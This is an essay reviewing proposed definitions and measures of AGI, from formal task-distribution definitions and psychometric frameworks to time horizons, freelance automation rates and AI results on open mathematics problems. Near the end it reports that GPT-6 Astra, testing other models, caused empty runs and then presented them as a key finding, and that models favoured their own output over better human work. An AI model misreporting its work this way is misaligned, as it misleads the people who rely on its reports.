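*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines an agent as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. The agent must also satisfy nine conditions. One of these, breadth, requires it to reach a set score on most tasks drawn from the distribution, for example 95% of them. Others concern learning from limited practice, benefiting from earlier tasks, and accurately judging its own chance of success.

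Majumdar proves that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses one distribution containing only a task the agent does well and another containing only a task it does badly. The result is unsurprising, but it means that the claim that a model is an AGI is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and their proportions.

Several of the stronger claims do not follow from the proofs. Majumdar argues that no agent can count as an AGI under every distribution of tasks. The argument relies on a correct theorem that, for a finite list of tasks, an agent's lowest average score across all distributions equals its score on its worst task. But this means that an agent that reaches the required score on every task also reaches it under every distribution. Such a standard would be very demanding, and most people would fail it on a varied list, but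 it is well defined.

Another theorem is supposed to show that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can make an agent stop being an AGI. The proof moves some probability to a task that the agent fails, and it has to move more than the failure rate that the definition allows. Suppose the limit is 5% and an agent fails 1% of tasks. Replacing 3% of the tasks with ones it fails raises its failure rate to about 4%, so it still qualifies. If it had failed 4.9% of tasks, replacing 0.2% would be enough to disqualify it. Small changes matter for agents close to the limit, as they do with any pass mark, and an evaluator can calculate how large a change would disqualify a given agent.

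The theorem on robustness has a similar gap. Under this theorem, an agent is not robust if an alteration to tasks, such as rewording the instructions, noticeably hurts its performance on any share of them above zero. This holds only if the definition allows no failures. If rewording noticeably hurts performance on 1% of tasks and the definition allows failures on 5%, the agent still satisfies the robustness condition.

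### Whether a program could certify an AGI

Majumdar also argues that no computer program, including one run by the AI itself, can reliably certify AGI. The argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), under which no program can examine arbitrary code and always decide correctly whether the code's behaviour has a given property, unless all code has the property or none does.

No program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. If such a program existed, it could be used to find out whether any given computation ends. The method would be to write an agent that first runs the computation and then, if it ends, behaves like a known AGI. The agent would be an AGI if the computation ends, and would never do anything if it runs forever. Testing the agent would therefore show whether the computation ends, and Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no program can decide this in every case.

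The argument depends on agents that might run forever, but Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If the budget is an hour per task, the certifier can run an agent for an hour and fail it if it hasn't finished its opening computation. If the list of tasks is finite, the certifier could in principle test the agent on all of them. Majumdar's proof therefore does not show that AGI is undecidable under the paper's own definition. AGI might be undecidable with an infinite family of tasks, but that would need another argument.

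Even a correct version would matter little for practical measurement, because evaluators do not need a perfect verdict on every program. Rice's theorem also covers the property of sorting lists correctly, yet programmers have proved that particular sorting programs work. For an AI system, an estimate is often enough. If an evaluator draws 1,000 tasks at random from the agreed distribution and the system fails 20, its true failure rate is very probably between 1% and about 3%, which is below a limit of 5%. A system could check a planned successor in the same way and accept a small risk of error, so Majumdar goes too far in calling self-improvement that relies on such checks "ill-posed". The relativity result is a more serious obstacle, because results on a sample from one distribution may be a poor guide to performance under another.

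### What the mathematics settles

Formal definitions make it possible to prove claims wrong. Because Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence exactly, Leike and Hutter could refute the hope that it ranks agents independently of the reference machine. Majumdar's definitions are clear enough for a reader to find the steps that fail. Nobody can refute a claim about "broad abilities at or above human level" in this way, because a defender can always say that they meant something slightly different.

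The free choice reappears in the weights that each definition gives to tasks. Legg and Hutter set them with a reference machine, Chollet with a value function and Majumdar with a probability distribution. A proof can show how much the weights matter, though not which weights are right. Suppose Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.5 in the card game, while Agent B scores 0.6 in both. A is ahead if the card game has less than three quarters of the weight. People who disagree about whether mazes or card games require more intelligence can still agree that A is ahead, as long as they all give the card game less weight than that.

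## Taking the definition from the study of human abilities

Formal definitions of intelligence still require someone to decide which tasks count and how much. Psychologists have worked on a related problem for more than a century by testing people's mental abilities and studying how those abilities are related. Most of that work had nothing to do with AI, so AI researchers who borrow from it cannot have shaped it to suit their own systems. Chollet borrowed only a list of the knowledge that a fair test may assume. Two later proposals also take their description of general intelligence from psychology.

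### A well-educated adult in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this precise, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human mental abilities, which has guided the design of most major intelligence tests since about 2000.

Psychologists built the theory by giving many tests to many people and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who are good at remembering words are also good at remembering numbers, but not especially good at judging shapes, then memory and visual processing are probably separate abilities. The theory has three levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze for a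 path, at the bottom.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also worked on the AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Their definition uses ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. They leave out touch and bodily movement, among other things, because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

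| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
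| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell which note is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Quickly pick the larger of two numbers | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A total of 100% means AGI. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which means they had no appreciable ability to learn something one day and use it the next.

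These scores are now old. In August 2026 the definition's website still had only the totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 from Hendrycks and colleagues, and the paper on human-AI coevolution still used their scores in November. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a system was unlikely to reach 100% within a year, but no newer model has an official score to check this against.

In principle, anyone could use the definition to score a model. It describes tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it less vulnerable than an ordinary benchmark to saturation and leaked answers. But two evaluators may grade the same model differently, whereas psychologists give intelligence tests under standard conditions to make scores comparable.

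The "well-educated adult" is also a higher standard than the phrase suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or rhythm. An AI system could therefore outscore most graduates and still fall short of AGI under this definition.

### What the equal weights decide

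Hendrycks and colleagues weight hearing, mathematics and the other abilities equally, at a tenth each, to reward breadth. These weights do not come from findings in psychology, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The choice of weights has a large effect on the total. If long-term memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven domains shared the rest, it would score 74%. GPT-5 would beat GPT-4 in both cases, because it does at least as well in every domain, but how far it falls short of 100% depends on the weights.

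A plain average also lets high scores in some domains make up for low scores in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. They therefore recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains along with the total.

### When strong domains cannot make up for weak ones

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but replaces the plain average with a family of averages:

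average = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, each from 0 to 100%, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. When p is 0, the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores, replaces it. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which a low score pulls down even further.

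Suppose there are only two domains, reasoning and memory. System A scores 50% in both. System B scores 90% in reasoning and 10% in memory.

| | Reasoning | Memory | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| System B | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30% | 18% |

For System B, the ordinary average is (90 + 10)/2 = 50. The geometric mean is the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30. The harmonic mean is 2/(1/90 + 1/10) = 18. Fourati's final score averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. System A still scores 50%, while System B scores about 31.5%.

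By this method, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the current text of the definition.) Most of the drop comes from the zero for long-term memory storage. If GPT-5 had scored 30% in that domain, its ordinary average would have risen only to 61%, but its score under Fourati's method would have risen to about 55%.

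A score this sensitive to one domain needs a very accurate measurement of that domain. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero however good the other scores were, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, in effect a millionth of full marks. Using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's score from 24% to about 36%, but a test with 50 questions could hardly distinguish an ability level of 1% from one of a millionth.

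The method also assumes that every domain is essential. A blind person with full marks in nine domains and zero for visual processing would have an ordinary average of 90%, but a geometric mean of 25% with Fourati's tiny number in place of the zero. Nobody would conclude that blind people lack general intelligence. The case for treating long-term memory as essential is much stronger, since a system without it can't learn on the job, but researchers have to argue separately for each domain.

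The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 got 6 of the 10 points for auditory processing, mostly for recognising speech, and none for rhythm. If rhythm had been a separate domain, it would have lowered the total as much as memory did.

Fourati supports the lower scores by comparing them with results on other tests. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to GPT-5's lower score of 24% than to 58%. But the tests don't share a common scale, so this may well be a coincidence. The method is more useful for warning readers that a respectable average can hide a disabling weakness.

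### Comparing machines with a sample of people

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, do without a total. Their framework comes from Google DeepMind, and one of its authors is Shane Legg, who earlier helped define universal intelligence. It draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as on psychological testing, and divides intelligence into ten faculties:

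- Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition includes monitoring one's own thinking, and executive functions include planning and resisting impulses.
- Two combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Hendrycks and colleagues list mathematics and reading as separate domains. DeepMind's list has neither, but it includes attention and metacognition as separate faculties. DeepMind also measures speed separately from its ten faculties, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Both groups started from research on human minds but produced different lists, so the research does not determine the list on its own.

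DeepMind proposes to give a system many tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, and report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms. The sample should represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. If the system gets 60% of the attention questions right and 70 people out of 100 do worse, it outperforms 70% of the sample on attention. This comparison is more informative than the raw score of 60%, which might reflect hard questions or a weak system. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks, including *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with people.

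They suggest that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share would be larger, but still less than half. A system slightly above the median in every faculty would have fewer weak points than most people, but most people would still beat it in at least one.

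DeepMind's framework had no results for real systems when it came out in March 2026, and the profiles it shows are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues say good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They want new tasks to stay private and an independent party to check both the tasks and the results, which would make it harder to train systems for the test.

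### Workarounds and tools

The two frameworks also differ on how to judge systems that compensate for a weakness. A model without lasting memory can work from a very long input that contains everything it needs, and a model that recalls facts incorrectly can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of general ability. DeepMind wants to measure what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and would normally test it with its built-in tools.

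Workarounds are hard to distinguish clearly from abilities. If long inputs are a workaround for poor memory, then writing out intermediate steps might equally be a workaround for poor reasoning, and people do that too. Hendrycks and colleagues have a practical reason to distrust long inputs, which become computationally demanding and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But a test lasting several weeks would reveal this failure without a ban on long inputs.

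Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind's approach has its own difficulty. If a system may search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. They also say that crediting a model with the intelligence of its harness is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison get the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test may still not measure the faculty it is named after.

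### How psychologists check what a test measures

Psychologists have long had to ask whether a test measures what its name suggests. The classic account is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). An employer who uses a test with blocks to predict job performance can check the scores against how people later perform. Someone who says that a test measures anxiety can't check it this way, because no single observation can serve as the final standard for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl argue that the evidence then has to come from a network of predictions about how the property relates to other things.

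In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Two kinds of check help to decide:

- **Agreement with related measures.** The test correlates at 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale.
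- **Independence from unrelated measures.** It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. If the test measured academic ambition, a relation with career aims would be likely.

The second check matters because tests can easily agree with each other. A test of "memory" that also agreed closely with tests of vocabulary, reasoning and arithmetic might just measure how well people take tests.

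A test first checked against a poor standard can also become a better standard itself. Psychologists first trusted Alfred Binet's intelligence test because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgments of their pupils. Yet by 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the test and ask what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl call this the "bootstraps" effect and compare it to the thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold.

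It would be circular to trust a test over people's impressions merely because it is a test. People had better reasons to trust the thermometer over their sense of touch: different observers got the same reading from it, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. A theory of heat later explained why it worked. Similar evidence can justify trusting an AI test over impressions. Hendrycks and colleagues already use their scores to argue that GPT-5 seems more general than it is. Their argument would be much stronger if their domain scores predicted, better than users' impressions do, which models fail at which kinds of work.

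When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to change whichever they think is wrong, but require them to test the changed version on new data. This keeps researchers from adjusting the theory and the test until they agree. "We do not first 'prove' the theory, and then validate the test", they write, nor the other way round. Tal described the same answer to the coordination problem in physics.

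### How often AI researchers make these checks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks justify them. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, checked against human decisions on 50 articles, reduced them to 522. A team of 29 experts then read these and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

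Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. But the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as an argument that the tasks resembled real ones. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, which is the first step in checking agreement, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

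Many of the reviewers' answers involved judgment. When two people independently reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a change of a few points would not alter the broad finding that many benchmark makers offer little evidence of what their benchmarks measure.

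Bean and colleagues also show how test questions written for people can overstate a language model's ability. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A language model might do well on these problems and still fail on the same kind of problem with larger numbers. The easy numbers are harmless when testing people, because someone who understands the method can use a calculator for harder arithmetic outside the contest.

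*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* applied both of Cronbach and Meehl's checks to many benchmarks. One problem it found was that the scoring method can affect results more than the subject matter does. In one analysis, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did.

Another problem concerned BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to their results on reasoning benchmarks than to their results on other bias benchmarks.

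Tests can also pass these checks. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones ranked models in nearly opposite orders, as their makers would expect. Weak separation between abilities such as reasoning and knowledge does not by itself invalidate the tests, because different abilities are correlated in people too, which is why the CHC theory puts general intelligence at the top.

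### Whether a human test carries over to a machine

Even a test that passes all these checks on people might measure something else in a machine. *Position* likens using human tests on language models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead.

The technical requirement is *measurement invariance*. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose two pupils are equally good at mathematics, but only one reads English well. If the questions are long word problems in English, the better reader will tend to score higher. The test is therefore not invariant between good and poor readers, and a difference in their scores would not show a difference in mathematical ability.

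*Position* uses a personality test to show how a humanlike score can mislead. People rate statements from 1 to 5, and the average person scores near the middle on most traits. Some statements are reversed, so that agreement counts against the trait. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything averages 3, because its 4s on the reversed statements are scored as 2s. The model would then look like a typical person even though its answers didn't depend on what the statements said.

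A result from *A Definition of AGI* raises a similar doubt about ability tests. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text but none for on-the-spot reasoning, although in people a good working memory generally helps with reasoning. A person asked to recall a list of words has to hold it in mind, but a language model still has the list in its input when it answers, so the task may not have tested GPT-4's working memory. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have had working memory but lacked something else that reasoning needs.

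The statistical methods behind the human theory may not suit AI models either. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) notes that bigger models tend to do better at nearly everything. When researchers use psychologists' methods to look for abilities behind models' scores, as the item-response approach also does, the main "ability" they find may largely reflect model size. Kearns found that a method that separately accounts for size fitted the scores better. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling alone.

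Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for only two models, which is too few for this kind of analysis. Researchers would need scores for many models to see whether the ten domains separate in machines as they do in people.

However, *Position* goes too far if its conclusion is that researchers should stop giving human tests to machines. Its objection is much weaker against the claim that a machine can or cannot do a task than against the claim that the machine has the human trait. A system that can't recall an address it was given this morning lacks a useful ability, whatever "long-term memory" means for a machine. *Position* itself accepts that comparisons with humans can provide insight into what models can do. Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both *Position* and *A Definition of AGI*, and the two papers are compatible if the scores only describe performance on the tasks.

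But a definition of AGI needs more than that. People care about a reasoning score because it is supposed to predict performance on problems outside the test. Researchers have barely begun to check whether it does so for machines. Decades of research support the inference for people, though unevenly. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown, because few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to test it rigorously.

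### Humans as both the goal and the yardstick

Both frameworks use humans to define the goal and to measure progress towards it. This is not circular in itself, because if the goal is to match human abilities, progress should be measured against those abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their definition concerns human-level AI, not economic value or superhuman ability.

The difficulty comes from assuming that any general intelligence must have the human pattern of abilities. Suppose a future system forgot everything overnight but could reread a complete record of its past in a second each morning, and so worked as well as a person who remembered. It might fail a test of human-style memory without lacking anything that mattered. Measuring more people would not reveal whether the system was generally intelligent, because people do not differ in this way.

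Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human thinking may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities that people lack. Their list already includes one such ability, processing text directly, whereas people can take in text only through senses such as sight or touch. They call the framework a starting point and expect to revise it. This is reasonable, but with each revision they will have to decide what is essential to general intelligence and what is only a human peculiarity.

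Borrowing the definition removes one source of circularity, because psychologists described reasoning, memory and attention by studying people, without relying on AI benchmarks. If a company's favourite benchmark leaves out memory, critics can cite a substantial body of research that the company did not write. But AI researchers still decide which abilities to borrow, how to weight them, what score is high enough and which tools to allow. Developers can also train for a borrowed test as easily as for any other.

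The reasoning could become circular again if researchers justified their ten domains only by pointing out that AI systems score unevenly on them. To prevent this, they would have to show that machines' results on tests of one faculty agree with each other and differ from their results on tests of other faculties. They would also have to show that a weakness in a faculty predicts failures at real tasks. For example, Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long projects, but they say researchers have yet to demonstrate such relationships.

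## Measuring progress by results outside AI research

A test of planning would be more convincing if models that did badly on it also failed at long projects. The projects would then serve as an *external criterion*, an outcome defined independently of the test that can be used to check it. Some researchers skip the test and track such outcomes directly, such as hours of human work, paid jobs or solved mathematics problems.

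### What makes a criterion external

A driving school that writes its own exam can report good results every year. Insurers' records of its former pupils' accidents are a better guide to its teaching, because accidents are defined independently of the school and people who have never taught driving can recognize them.

Similar conditions apply to AI. People should choose the outcome without reference to AI systems, since otherwise a high or low score may only reflect that choice. People outside AI research should also be able to judge whether a system has achieved the outcome, or the field could decide afterwards what counts as success. ARC-AGI-3 meets only the second condition. Anyone can see whether a player has finished a level, but the designers looked for games that machines would find hard.

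Neither condition prevents developers from training for the outcome, so Goodhart's law still applies. It does less damage when the outcome is valuable in itself, as when a driving school concentrates on preventing accidents.

### Human working time

METR's time horizon, which Ho and colleagues used to check their benchmark fit, expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the usual version, with a success rate of 50%. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and assigns each task the average time of those who finished it. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

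chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, H is the model's horizon and a is the slope. With a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, a model should complete half of all four-hour tasks, 73% of two-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human time, and the model itself may take much less. A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can rely on the model for four hours' worth of work, because if the required success rate were 80%, its horizon would be only about an hour and a half.

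METR's equation has the same form as the one behind Epoch AI's index, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it instead of by the scores of AI systems. Time also has a natural zero, which the index lacks, so it is meaningful to say that one horizon is twice as long as another.

The time a task takes people is still an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

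METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure METR researcher David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Despite working at METR, Cotra (2026) declined to take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

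The interval is so wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the original tasks mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. When a model rarely fails such tasks, its results give little evidence of how long tasks must be before its success rate drops to half. The test also has few of the longest tasks, and Cotra says that METR more often had to guess how long those would take people. Measured human times are therefore scarcest for the tasks needed to test the strongest models.

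Later in the year, METR also relied on evidence that outsiders can check less easily than a measured time. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

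The trend over time is more reliable than any single horizon. METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that one expert finishes in two hours and two others abandon counts as a two-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or to anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours for Opus 4.6. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the human times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

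The time horizon meets the two conditions fairly well for short tasks. The time a programmer needs to fix a bug doesn't depend on AI, and any competent programmer can tell whether the fix works. But METR chose the tasks to test AI systems, so a computer can present them and usually mark them.

### Paid work

A client who pays for a floor plan or an animation wants the work itself, not evidence about AI. Paid work is also a suitable measure of progress under economic definitions of AGI, such as OpenAI's.

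The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. One project that Clark (2026) lists in *Import AI 464* is to re-create a client's engagement ring. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

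When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent had a rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better harnesses, so not all of the increase comes from the models. Anthropic has since released stronger versions of Fable.

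The index is one of the better external criteria because its projects came from the freelance market, and an architect with no interest in AI could compare two floor plans. But the evaluators stand in for the client, who might have been more or less strict.

A commenter on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) noticed that GPT-5 had automated only 1.7% of the index's 240 projects, although it scored 57% on the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues. The figures are compatible because the 57% is an average over abilities, while the 1.7% counts finished projects. A freelancer who draws beautifully but sends a file that won't open has not completed the job. Still, anyone who took the 57% to mean that GPT-5 could do about half of what people do would have greatly overestimated how much freelance work it could complete.

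OpenAI's GDPval also uses work tasks, from fields chosen by their share of the economy. OpenAI designed it for experts outside AI research to grade by hand. But Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the results people usually report come from another version, GDPval-AA, which a language model grades. Even if the tasks are the same, people outside AI research no longer judge the work in that version.

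### The standard expected of an employee

Epoch AI took a more direct approach by giving AI models tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, published in October 2026. Six models each got 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of new research. The models had about the same background information as a new employee, a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

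Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these empty runs as a key finding about the models.

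The second round, in November, included newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's own index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

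A model can meet 65% or 82% of requirements on average and still complete no tasks, because completing a task means meeting all of its requirements. If a task had ten requirements and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it would complete the task about 1% of the time. With an 82% chance, it would complete the task about 14% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why models can fail every task for a long period and then improve fairly quickly. The 17-point gap between Fable and Astra may therefore matter more in practice than it appears to.

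Epoch AI's standard is less external than it looks. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. They disclosed this, and it was sensible, but it makes the list depend partly on what AI cannot do. If they had kept the chart, Fable 5.1 would probably have passed at least one task in October. The judges are also insiders, because although anyone can see that a chart is cluttered, it takes someone who studies AI to say whether an experiment on language models is worth running.

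The November study also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is a strong reason to be wary of tests such as GDPval-AA.

### Problems that mathematicians had already posed

Open problems in mathematics meet both conditions better than any kind of office work. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859, so nobody chose it because AI systems were good or bad at it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's Claude models. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without relying on any opinion about intelligence.

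Solving a single famous problem could be luck, so it is useful to count results over a whole list. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. This was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four. Counterexamples, which might be an easier kind of result, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

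Someone still has to check that the statement proved in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind, because Lean can establish only that the conclusion follows. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis, which is well known and short to state, but it takes more work for a large batch of problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 problems, of which 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

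Mathematicians could at least read the papers themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite constructions, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative". OpenAI was not paying him for this assessment, and he was well placed to judge what was new.

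Outsiders can judge whether a problem is solved much more easily than they can judge what the AI contributed. Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, and the finished proof doesn't show who supplied which idea. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results in its October batch, which leaves readers unsure how much help the model had with the others.

Problems listed as "open" may also be ambiguous or already solved. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collected on a website. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the list changed from "open" to "solved", but some of these had been solved years earlier and the site had not recorded it. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it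 shows skill at searching rather than at mathematics.

### A mathematics test written for AI

FrontierMath Tier 4 covers some of the same topics but is a benchmark, with questions written for AI systems and answers known in advance. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as Latent Space reported on the day of the model's release, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

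An audit by Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4 of FrontierMath, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose after the corrections, although the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Before the audit, a model could lose marks for a correct answer because the answer key was wrong. This cannot happen with an open problem, which has no answer key.

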